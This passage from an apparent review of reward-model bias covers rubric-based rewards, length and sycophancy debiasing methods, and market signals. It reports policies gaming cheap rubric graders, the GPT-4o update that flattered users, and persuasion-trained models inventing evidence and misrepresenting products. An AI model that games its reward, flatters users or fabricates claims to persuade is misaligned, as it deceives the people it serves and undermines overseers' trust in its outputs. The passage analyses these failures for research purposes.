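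The constraint is weaker than a deliberate penalty. If the rankings favor a positive weight on sycophancy, the constrained fit will usually set that weight to zero, so the reward does not penalize sycophancy. A constraint also would not have stopped length from affecting the reward again through detail, since detail is desirable and is allowed a positive weight.

### Gender bias in the preference labels

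Gaebler and colleagues also tested a bias that their rubric can barely represent. They had a model recommend one of two jobs to a person, and varied only the person's name and pronouns. Women held at least 90% of the jobs in one occupation and at most 10% in the other. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their demographic group, but it doesn't record which group benefits. A weight on that item can therefore discourage unequal treatment in general, but it can't specifically reward stereotypes.

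They took the AI preferences and flipped each one that went against the gender stereotype with probability q, which they raised from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. This raised the share of preferences that matched the stereotype from 52–58%, depending on the model, to 100%. They refitted the rubric reward at each step and fine-tuned five ordinary reward models, ranging from the old DeBERTa model to one with 27 billion parameters. They then used each reward to choose between two candidate responses for 1,000 new cases, each presented once with a woman's name and once with a man's, and trained policies on the chosen responses.

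The policies trained on the ordinary rewards recommended stereotypical jobs much more often as q rose. They also recommended stereotypical films more often, a task they weren't trained on. The policies trained on the rubric rewards changed little on either task, with or without sign constraints.

The comparison somewhat favours the rubric. The ordinary models trained only on 400 job preferences. The rubric reward used 200 of these and about 600 unaltered rankings from the other tasks, which diluted the bias. The results probably still differ mainly because the rubric cannot represent the stereotype, but part of the gap comes from the difference in training data.

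The same protection is also unlikely to work against a preference for long or elaborate answers. Length probably correlates with several of the rubric's criteria for helpfulness, while stereotypical job choices have little to do with its other items.

### Criteria recovered from the data

A developer can also extract candidate criteria from preference data, rather than start from a constitution, and ask people which ones to accept. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) look for a short list of written principles that lets a language model reproduce the original choices. A language model proposes principles that might explain individual comparisons. The algorithm then groups similar proposals, takes one from each group, tests how well each predicts the choices, and keeps the best.

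To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 comparisons, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 comparisons from three datasets. In comparisons where a given principle applied, the answer with a numbered list won 62% to 73% of the time, depending on the dataset, and the "overly lengthy" answer won 52% to 58%. Vague answers won only about 26% of the time in Chatbot Arena and PRISM.

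Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles only correlate with people's choices, and that several different lists may explain the same data equally well. If raters like long answers, the algorithm might return "provides more detail" as a principle. A reviewer would accept that, though they would probably reject "overly lengthy".

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) finds features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the numerical representation of a text into many components, only a few of which are active at once. The paper distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how the paired responses differ, from the preferences its raters express. If both responses in every pair are polite, for example, the data can't show whether raters prefer politeness. Across seven datasets, a small number of readable features accounted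 for most of the preference signal. In an earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, 5 to 10 features accounted for much of the signal in six datasets.

Movva and colleagues also found that users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tend to vote against refusals. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. The researchers used the features to correct the data but did not limit the reward to them.

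Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, report that preference models built on automatically discovered features were as accurate and robust as those built on the expert-chosen features of Go and colleagues. But accuracy here means predicting the labels, so a feature that captures a rater bias will count as a success until someone removes it.

### What happens when a policy trains against a rubric

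The most serious evidence against rubrics comes from reinforcement learning. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Each question had its own list of criteria with preset weights, and the reward was essentially the weighted share of criteria that an AI grader marked as satisfied. A panel of three stronger models checked the grader's decisions.

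They compared a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a better one, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of each. Every 25 training steps, they measured the weighted share of criteria newly credited to the policy that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
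|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the cheap grader, most of the new credit it gave was undeserved. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the score of the policy trained with this grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The cheap grader made about seven times as many errors as the other grader, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, for a claim that the answer only implied, or for mentioning the right general topic.

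Better grading didn't solve the problem. In the medical run with the better grader, the panel preferred the final policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when applying the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without one. On a seven-point scale, the final policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

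Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the rubric weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to checking for errors or unwanted content. It's much easier to list what an answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. As training continued, the answers got longer and made more false claims. The evidence is correlational, and the judges without a rubric were also AI models with their own biases. But the result looks very much like the worked example on a large scale, where criteria meant to reward completeness end up rewarding length again.

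Several groups are working on remedies. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a grader known biases to observe when a policy begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the policy doesn't optimise a fixed rubric. This might make a grader's mistakes harder to exploit, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts.

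Gaebler and colleagues have a partial answer to these results. Their rubric includes many undesirable behaviours, which can carry negative weights, and covers far more than the few facts an answer should contain. However, their policies only imitated the best of two to nine ready-made responses, so the experiments did not test whether a policy would find new ways to raise the score. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and add that optimisation pressure may shift to behaviours the rubric leaves out. Testing the method under reinforcement learning would take a lot of computation, since every new response needs 89 grades. Gemma alone produced about 2.35 million grades in the existing experiments.

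Grading errors are also a concern because the same model grades the responses, ranks them and then learns from the result. If it mistakes confidence for accuracy in both grading and ranking, the fit will give the "accuracy" score a large weight, and the model will be rewarded for confidence. Reading the weights wouldn't reveal this because the score would still be labeled "accuracy".

### How much accuracy does the restriction cost?

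A short list of criteria can't capture everything that people respond to, and Findeis and colleagues accept that an ordinary reward model may be preferable when accuracy is critical. On requests where helpfulness and safety conflict, the rubric rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with established reward models on how to rank responses about as much as those models agreed with each other. For GPT-OSS the rank correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was lower on the other tasks.

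Gaebler and colleagues reply that closer agreement isn't necessarily desirable, because the established models may themselves reward sycophancy. The admissions experiment supports this, since the model that was worse at predicting the biased labels was better at predicting the truth. But lower agreement with the labels could mean either that the bias is gone or that the rubric omits an important criterion. A developer can't tell which from the labels alone, and so needs an outside check, such as questions with known answers. On standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following, the policies that Gaebler and colleagues trained scored broadly the same across different weights, though some scored below the original model.

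A missing criterion can also create a bias that isn't in the labels. Isley and colleagues found that with unaltered scores, their embedding model favoured women by 0.64 points, although the officers' scores showed no significant gender difference after controlling for the rubric criteria. They attribute this to the embeddings missing some relevant information, for which gender served as a substitute. An incomplete rubric could have the same effect if any of its items correlates with something it omits.

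### Who decides what is plausible?

Restricting the reward requires someone to choose which factors it may include. In the admissions study, the staff of one programme chose them, and Isley and colleagues say there is no consensus even on how much leadership experience should count. For the language models, the factors came from Anthropic's constitution, as another of Anthropic's models interpreted it. Gaebler and colleagues don't claim to settle whose values a model should follow. They argue that an explicit reward lets people see and revise these choices, while similar choices are hidden in an ordinary reward model.

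Limiting the reward to plausible factors helps, but plausibility is a weak filter because people are good at thinking of reasons. Requiring an economic rationale before trading on a pattern in past prices has the same weakness. Numbered lists can make an answer easier to follow, hedging can show honesty, and a long answer may be thorough. A reviewer could therefore approve criteria for all three, and their weights would still be learned from the same biased labels.

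## Can a bias be removed from a reward model's internals or scores?

Developers can remove much of a reward model's preference for length or confident wording without collecting new preference data, usually with little loss of general accuracy. But many of these corrections make the score independent of length even where longer answers are better. A preference for answers that agree with the user is harder to remove.

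### Subtracting a length term from the score

The simplest correction is a length penalty, which replaces r(x, y) with r(x, y) − α|y|, where |y| is the number of characters in the response. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tested it with α = 0.001, which subtracts one point for every 1,000 characters. The effect of this penalty depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. On RewardBench2, Fein and colleagues found that the average gap between chosen and rejected responses was 10.7 points for one Skywork model and 0.005 points for the old DeBERTa model. The same penalty would have a modest effect on the Skywork model's scores but would outweigh everything else in the DeBERTa model's scores.

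Across 33 reward models, the penalty raised average accuracy on RewardBench by just over two points. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21, because some models hardly changed while others ended up giving shorter responses higher scores.

Huang and colleagues therefore estimate the length effect from the scores themselves. They assume that a score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length, r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(|y|). They fit a smooth curve r̂(|y|) through the scores of many responses and subtract it:

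$$r_{\text{cal}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat r(|y|).$$

The curve comes from locally weighted regression, which fits a straight line around each length and gives more weight to responses close to that length. Calibrating 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred scores are enough for a useful correction.

This raised average RewardBench accuracy by 2.9 points, lowered no model's accuracy by much more than one point, and cut the average correlation with length to 0.02. Huang and colleagues then used the calibrated scores to label preference pairs for DPO. A Llama 3 policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 41.8% with the original reward, 50.0% with the penalty and 51.4% with calibration, so the crude penalty achieved most of the gain. Calibration reduced average response length from 2,404 characters to 1,867. With calibration, the policy averaged 61.9 on eight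 ability tests, compared with 60.5 under the original reward and 62.7 before DPO.

Both measures favour this kind of correction. The win rate already adjusts for length, and on RewardBench, always picking the shorter response is right 60% of the time overall and 90% of the time on the hard chat questions. Subtracting 1.4 times the estimated length effect worked slightly better there than subtracting it once, so some of the accuracy gain probably comes from the benchmark's tilt towards short answers.

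### When longer answers really are better

Calibration needs enough responses of every length and a bias that changes gradually with length. It also needs average true quality to be the same at every length, which is a much less plausible assumption. If longer answers tend to be better, the fitted curve includes some of that quality, and subtracting the curve removes it from the scores.

In the earlier worked example, the biased reward gave accuracy a weight of 0.67 and length a weight of 0.27, and the two features had a correlation of 0.5. The average score therefore rises by 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.27 = 0.60 for each unit of length. Calibration subtracts this rise, which leaves length with a weight of −0.33. An extra unit of length used to make up for losing 0.4 units of accuracy, but now it lowers the score as much as losing 0.5 units would, so the correction is slightly worse than the bias. Calibrating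 a good reward model that gives length no weight would produce the same ratio (0.80 for accuracy and −0.40 for length). Any method that makes a linear score of these two features uncorrelated with length must produce this ratio.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and let developers scale the subtraction up or down. But to choose the scale, developers need to know how much of the length effect reflects better answers, and they can't learn that from the scores.

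Pooling prompts is also a problem because it applies the same curve to a request for a date and a request for an essay, even though raw scores on different prompts aren't comparable. When Fein and colleagues selected the best of 64 responses to the same prompt, pooled calibration removed less of the length correlation than their own method, which edits the model's internal state.

They also cite Bu and colleagues (2025), who observed that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect, which lowers performance. Users who wanted a long answer are the most likely to be harmed. These corrections can also change behavior other than length. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty made a policy more overconfident.

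### Penalising dependence during training

A developer who is willing to retrain can add a term to the loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + \lambda\, D(r, Z),$$

where D measures how strongly the scores depend on an unwanted feature Z. Most of the methods differ in their choice of D.

ODIN, a method from 2024, puts two output heads on the same network. It trains one head to produce scores that correlate with response length and the other to produce scores that don't. The developer discards the length head before training a policy. ODIN measures dependence on length with a standard correlation coefficient, which captures only linear relationships.

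Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network f to predict a reward model's scores from response length alone, and found that the relationship was nonlinear. The predicted score rose steadily up to about 100 tokens, rose more slowly up to about 200, and had no clear trend after that. A fixed penalty per token would therefore penalise long responses too heavily. Their method penalises the correlation between the score r and the fitted curve, D = |ρ(r, f(|y|))|, where |y| is the response length. It updates the two networks in turn, eight steps at a time, so that the curve still fits the reward model as it changes.

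They compared the methods on pairs from HH-RLHF, using a model with seven billion parameters:

| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen response longer | Rejected response longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8% | 80.1% | 58.7% |
| ODIN | 70.3% | 78.7% | 60.0% |
| Fitted curve | 69.0% | 71.2% | 67.4% |

Curve fitting nearly eliminated the difference between the last two columns but lowered overall accuracy by 1.8 points. ODIN had little effect, though this result comes from a rerun by the developers of a competing method. The accuracy lost to curve fitting may not matter much, since some of it could come from no longer predicting raters' preference for length. When the reward model picked the best of eight responses, the unadjusted win rate against the starting model rose from 74.0% to 75.3%, and average length fell from 752 characters to 660. But Zhao and colleagues concede that zero correlation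 with length may be the wrong target, because people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

**Full independence.** A score can be uncorrelated with length and still depend on it, for example by favouring both very short and very long answers. *Beyond Reward Hacking* therefore sorts responses into bins by length and compares the whole distribution of scores in every pair of bins:

$$D = \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big).$$

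The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions is the largest difference between their averages of any single function in a family of smooth functions. With the usual families, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. The MMD penalty works for any feature that developers can sort into bins. An *unconditional* version compares all responses, while a *conditional* version compares winners only with winners and losers only with losers, so it still allows winners to be longer on average.

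In the sycophancy test, users suggested the correct answer, and the researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of most winning responses. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, 92.7% of test prompts had this phrase in all 50 sampled responses. The unconditional penalty reduced that share to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%. This shows that the penalty can make a stock phrase less common, but because the users were right, it doesn't show whether the penalty stops a policy from agreeing with false claims.

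The penalties had unpredictable effects on accuracy. The researchers also trained policies to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular topic, such as food. On restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty removed nearly all of the bias and raised accuracy above 97%. On film reviews that mentioned the topic, it cut average accuracy from 74% to 58%, not far above chance. The unconditional penalty raised average accuracy on those film reviews to 88% but removed less of the bias. On a test of unequal treatment by gender, race and age, the unconditional penalty did better, lowering the average discrimination score from 0.121 to 0.058.

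### Splitting the internal representation

All of these methods need someone to name the feature. CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tries to avoid this. It encodes the reward model's internal state h as two vectors, z_c (meant to be causal) and z_n (meant to be non-causal), and computes the reward from z_c alone. Leaving out a smaller term that keeps z_n from growing, the encoder's loss is

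$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(z_c) + \lambda_1 \mathrm{KL}(z_c) + \lambda_2 \lVert h - \hat h(z_c, z_n)\rVert^2 - \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(z_n).$$

The KL term limits how much information z_c can carry. The squared term makes the two vectors together preserve what was in h. The last term trains an extra head to predict the labels from z_n, while training the encoder to make those predictions fail.

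This loss does not distinguish what makes an answer better from what merely predicts the label. If raters like long answers, length predicts the labels, so the last term pushes information about length out of z_n. The squared term then favors keeping that information in z_c, which determines the reward. Only the limit on information counteracts this, and nothing makes it remove information about length before information about accuracy.

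CausalRM did better in tests than this argument suggests. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of winning responses and 20% of losing ones in the training data, and to 30% of all test responses. Average accuracy on HH-RLHF fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model and by 1.7 for CausalRM. It fell by 4.0 points for InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information without splitting the representation, so limiting information probably explains most of the benefit.

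Without the added phrase, CausalRM was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model, scoring 72.3% against 70.6% on HH-RLHF and 70.1% against 67.9% on familiar mathematics problems. Policies trained with it also solved more of those problems (74.0% against 67.8%). The method seems useful, but calling it "causal" overstates what its loss can do.

The first theorem in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a model that matches the distribution of the data recovers the non-spurious variables behind a text, up to a reversible re-encoding. An invertible function must generate the text from hidden variables, and developers must be able to measure a stand-in S for the spurious feature, such as length. Any event that depends on the spurious variables must also have a different probability under at least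 two values of S.

But the theorem defines "non-spurious" as statistically independent of S. If S is length and accurate answers tend to be longer, accuracy counts as spurious under this definition, which is the same overcorrection as in the worked example.

The second theorem needs no stand-in and uses differences between raters instead. Its main assumptions are:

- Each rater's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden variables, plus independent noise from a distribution that reveals its own parameters.
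- The hidden variables and the raters' weights each vary in as many independent directions as there are hidden variables, and the weights don't cancel out systematically.
- Every rater cares about every non-spurious variable.
- No spurious variable influences every rater.

The method then keeps whatever all the raters share. If they all like long answers, it keeps length, and Ng and colleagues say that such a factor would be indistinguishable from a causal one. The third condition is at least as doubtful, because if some raters never check facts, accuracy isn't common to all of them and the method may discard it.

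The experiments use small, old language models and cover only the case with a known stand-in. In a sycophancy test similar to the one in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, the new method's worst accuracy across test conditions was 63%, compared with 54% for the independence penalty, 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. For now, the proof is mainly useful for showing what sort of data a developer would need.

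### Editing a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues leave the training alone and remove a direction from the model's internal state. They collect examples with a feature and matching examples without it, subtract the average internal state of one group from that of the other, and scale the result to length 1. With this direction as p, the edit is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

They call this *mechanistic reward shaping*. If the reward is linear in the internal state, r = wᵀh + b, the edit is equivalent to replacing the weights w with w − α(wᵀp)p.

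For length, each pair of examples is a short and a long correct solution to the same school mathematics problem. This choice makes the method attractive. In the worked example, such pairs differ only in length, so removing the direction between them gives length a weight of exactly zero and leaves accuracy's weight at 0.67, regardless of how length and accuracy correlate in ordinary text.

The table shows how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to a wrong one, before and after the edit.

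| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen, 0.6 billion | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama, 8 billion | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |

The same procedure reduced a bias toward longer responses in one model and toward shorter responses in the others. Without length as a cue, the DeBERTa model's accuracy fell to about chance.

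The edit for hedging worked even better. After it, hedging a correct answer lowered every model's accuracy by less than two points, compared with an average of 22.6 before. The edited models still scored the direct answer higher on questions whose answers they had ranked correctly, and mostly scored the hedged one higher on the rest. Effects of answer order shrank in some models and barely changed in others.

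Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length edit and stayed at 70.1% with the hedging edit. Removing several directions at once also lowered it to 69.3%. No model lost much more than two points, but the formal test only ruled out an average loss of five points or more. When the edited models picked the best of 64 solutions to new school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

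The strength of the edit needs tuning for each model. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between a reward model's preferred confidence label (low, medium or high) and whether its answer was right. For one Skywork model, an edit with α = 1 raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but α = 1.5 eliminated it. For another, α = 1 lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13.

Edits also change the scale of the scores. Removing the hedging direction shrank one Skywork model's average score gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. If a developer trains a policy with the same KL coefficient β, the KL penalty counts almost four times as much relative to the reward. The policy will drift less from its starting model, which could look like successful debiasing.

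### Choosing the edits automatically

*BiasReducer* picks its edits separately for each new dataset. It trains a network similar to a sparse autoencoder on the differences between winning and losing responses, and ties certain components to named attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. If z_a is the component for attribute a, the edit to the reward weights is

$$C_a = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z_a), \qquad w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^{\top}C_a}{C_a^{\top}C_a}\,C_a.$$

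This is the projection that Fein and colleagues use, but along a different direction. The researchers choose the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on validation pairs within a fixed limit. For a new dataset, the method applies the edits for the attributes that most affect the scores, without using any preference labels.

| Benchmark, average of five reward models | Original | Fine-tuned with the *RRM* procedure | *BiasReducer*, several edits |
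|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard split | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena pairs where people chose the shorter response | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The largest gain, on the Arena pairs, raises the average model's accuracy to chance level. The edits stopped these models from systematically picking the longer response, but on average the models still didn't detect what made people prefer the shorter one. All three benchmarks also focus on bias, so they provide little evidence about pairs where style and quality favor the same response. Hong and colleagues' score penalty and the reweighted training data both lost accuracy on such pairs.

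The covariance C_a comes from ordinary responses, in which length and accuracy are correlated, so the edit again risks overcorrecting. At full strength (λ = 1), it changes the worked example's weights to 0.43 for accuracy and −0.21 for length, which ranks every pair exactly as calibration did. A λ of about 0.56 would reduce the length weight to zero. The accuracy budget may keep λ near a sensible value but can't guarantee it, because the validation labels also contain the raters' biases.

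Using the autoencoder's decoder vector for an attribute improved each benchmark score by only about half a point, compared with 6 to 16 points for a single edit along the covariance. Finding a component that represents length is evidently not enough to remove the model's reliance on length.

In reinforcement learning, the edited rewards also led to shorter responses without lowering quality, at least at the scale tested. A Qwen policy averaged 331 words per response when trained with the original reward and 285 with the edited one, close to its average of 274 before training. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated quality at 4.29 out of 10 with the original reward and 4.53 with the edited one. A small Llama policy also wrote shorter responses with the edited reward, and their quality stayed the same.

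### Why agreement and style resist removal

Fein and colleagues tried the same projection on sycophancy, but couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or making something else worse. In their account, agreement lies along the same direction in the model's internal state as signals the reward model needs.

Agreement with the user could be hard to separate from correctness inside a reward model for at least two reasons. First, if users are usually right, responses that agree with them are usually correct, so the average difference between the model's activations on agreeing and disagreeing responses reflects both agreement and correctness. Removing that direction removes some of both, though better-matched examples could fix this. Second, the reward model may use the user's suggestion as evidence about the answer. This is harder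 to fix because the suggestion then shifts the model's internal estimate of what is correct, and there is no separate "agreement" component to remove. A linear edit also applies the same change everywhere, while the right amount of deference depends on whether the user is likely to know the answer.

Sensitivity to the style of particular language models is hard to remove for a different reason. Its direction and strength vary with the model the text resembles, and Fein and colleagues suspect that it has several sources, which depend on the prompt and combine non-linearly. Removing one direction can't deal with all of them.

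*BiasReducer* appears to do better on sycophancy. The judge's sycophancy score for the Llama policy was 0.11 after training with the original reward and 0.03 with the edited one. But the edited reward combined corrections for several attributes, and the score measures sycophancy in the policy's responses generally. It doesn't show whether the policy still agrees with users who are right, a behavior Fein and colleagues found hard to preserve.

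## How does human feedback differ from market signals?

Correcting a reward model usually requires a judgement of quality from someone other than the original raters. Some market signals look promising for this because the people who produce them lose something when they are wrong, as people who buy, bet or invest usually do. Other market signals lack this advantage, and a model that learns from sales can develop much the same faults as one that learns from ratings.

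| Signal | Does an error cost the person who makes it? | Can others profit by correcting it? | Does an outcome settle the question? | Does a pattern fade once exploited? | What does it measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid ratings | Only if the employer notices | No | Only where someone can check the answer | No | A stranger's approval |
| Free user ratings | Not at the time of rating | No | Sometimes, but after the rating | Only if users tire of it | The user's approval at that moment |
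| Sales | Yes, the buyer has paid | Partly, through rival sellers and reviewers | Partly, when the buyer uses the product | Slowly, as buyers learn | Willingness to pay, given what the buyer believes |
| Asset prices | Yes | Yes, if trading is cheap enough | Never finally, though later returns give evidence | Partly | What traders think future payments are worth, allowing for risk |
| Prediction markets | Yes | Yes, if trading is cheap enough | Yes, usually by a known date | Probably | Belief about one stated event |

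The most important difference is that traders can profit from other people's mistakes. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens trades at 60 cents, but the true chance is 50%. Anyone who notices can sell the contract and earn 10 cents on average, and their selling pushes the price down. If raters overvalue long answers, someone who notices can add a few better labels, but they earn nothing for the correction and the other raters outvote them.

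Economists distinguish cheap talk, in which the speaker risks nothing, from costly commitment. *StakeBench* (Pei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) linked 560,876 comments on two prediction-market sites to the commenters' bets, and used the bets as labels instead of an annotator's impression of the text. Fifteen language models guessed from the comments which side each commenter had backed, and were right only 51% to 60% of the time when they gave an answer. People's comments may therefore be a poor guide to their bets, although the models may also have missed some clues. Bets are an imperfect record of belief too, since a trader may place one to offset another risk.

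### Thumbs up in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

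A new reward can do this without altering the old one. If the primary reward takes off one point for flattery and the thumbs reward adds two, flattery pays as soon as the thumbs reward has more than a third of the total weight. (These numbers are invented; the explanation doesn't give the real weights.)

Users who tried the new model in a small A/B test seemed to like it. But such a test measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so if users like flattery, a flattering model gets better test results as well as a higher reward. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

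The episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI also describes its explanation as an early assessment. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would help where users discover that advice was bad and become less satisfied, but less where they enjoy the flattery and never find out.

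### Sales, votes and persuasion

A sale shows that a buyer expected the product to be worth its price. The seller may have created that expectation, so a model can raise sales by describing a good product well or by misrepresenting a bad one.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. For each input, a model wrote competing messages, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the message the majority preferred. In the version shown here, it also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content.

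| Task | Model | Win rate against original model | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
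| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm rose in most cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased for both models. But disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell, and some increases were tiny. If Llama wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, the number of misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. The rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from about 17 to 49, is much less likely to be chance.

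The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from the simpler training method and the deceptive marketing figure from the method in the table.

These "sales" are a kind of rating, since nobody paid for a product, used it or sent it back. El and Zou ran one test with people, who chose the trained Llama model's description over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The gain in appeal carried over to people, but they too were only saying what they would be more likely to buy. The experiment had no refunds, reviews or consumer law, which might restrain a real seller, so it is better evidence about optimising for a persuaded audience than about markets.

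Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, made persuasion the explicit goal. They used historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and a second model played a juror who reported the probability of convicting. After three rounds, the prosecutor received the reward

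$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f,$$

where μ₀ and μ₃ are the juror's probabilities at the start and end, and r_f rewards correct formatting. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the prosecutor's claims were true.

For the smaller of the two main models, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 with a stubborn juror whose belief started at 0.1. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, which were not in their training. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger belief shifts, so the reward didn't require lying, but it gave the model no reason to avoid it.

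The models may not have invented all of these claims deliberately. As training went on, they became worse at recognising invented claims when the researchers asked about them. Extra training made them nearly perfect at this, but they used almost as many misaligned strategies as before. Penalising these strategies directly cut them by more than half, but it also reduced the gain in persuasiveness, with the belief shift rising by only 26% to 27%. The same model acted as the juror and counted the misconduct, so it may have missed falsehoods that it also accepted as a juror.

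The juror lost nothing by believing a false claim, whereas a trader who bought a contract because of one would lose money when the truth came out, so they would have some reason to check it first.

### What finance has learned about spurious patterns

Traders have money at stake, yet researchers still find many spurious patterns in asset prices because they can test so many possible patterns on past data. A *backtest* calculates how a trading rule would have performed on past data. Researchers usually judge the result by its t-statistic, the average return divided by its standard error. A worthless rule has less than a 5% chance of producing a t-statistic above 2 or below −2, so 300 independent, worthless rules would produce about 14 apparent successes on average. With a threshold of 3, they would produce fewer than one.

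Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) argue in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* that a new predictor of stock returns needs a t-statistic above 3, and that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. But Chen and Zimmermann (2018) estimate in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* that correcting for publication bias lowers the returns of 156 published strategies by only 12%, and that a t-statistic threshold of 1.8 is enough for predictors that can survive journal review.

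Data from after the original study provide a more direct test. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published predictors whose returns averaged 0.58% a month in the original samples. Returns were 26% lower after the sample ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. The 26% drop is an upper limit on the effect of statistical bias, since some traders may have found the patterns before publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the publications. Returns fell less among stocks that were risky or expensive to trade, as one would expect if trading was weakening the patterns.

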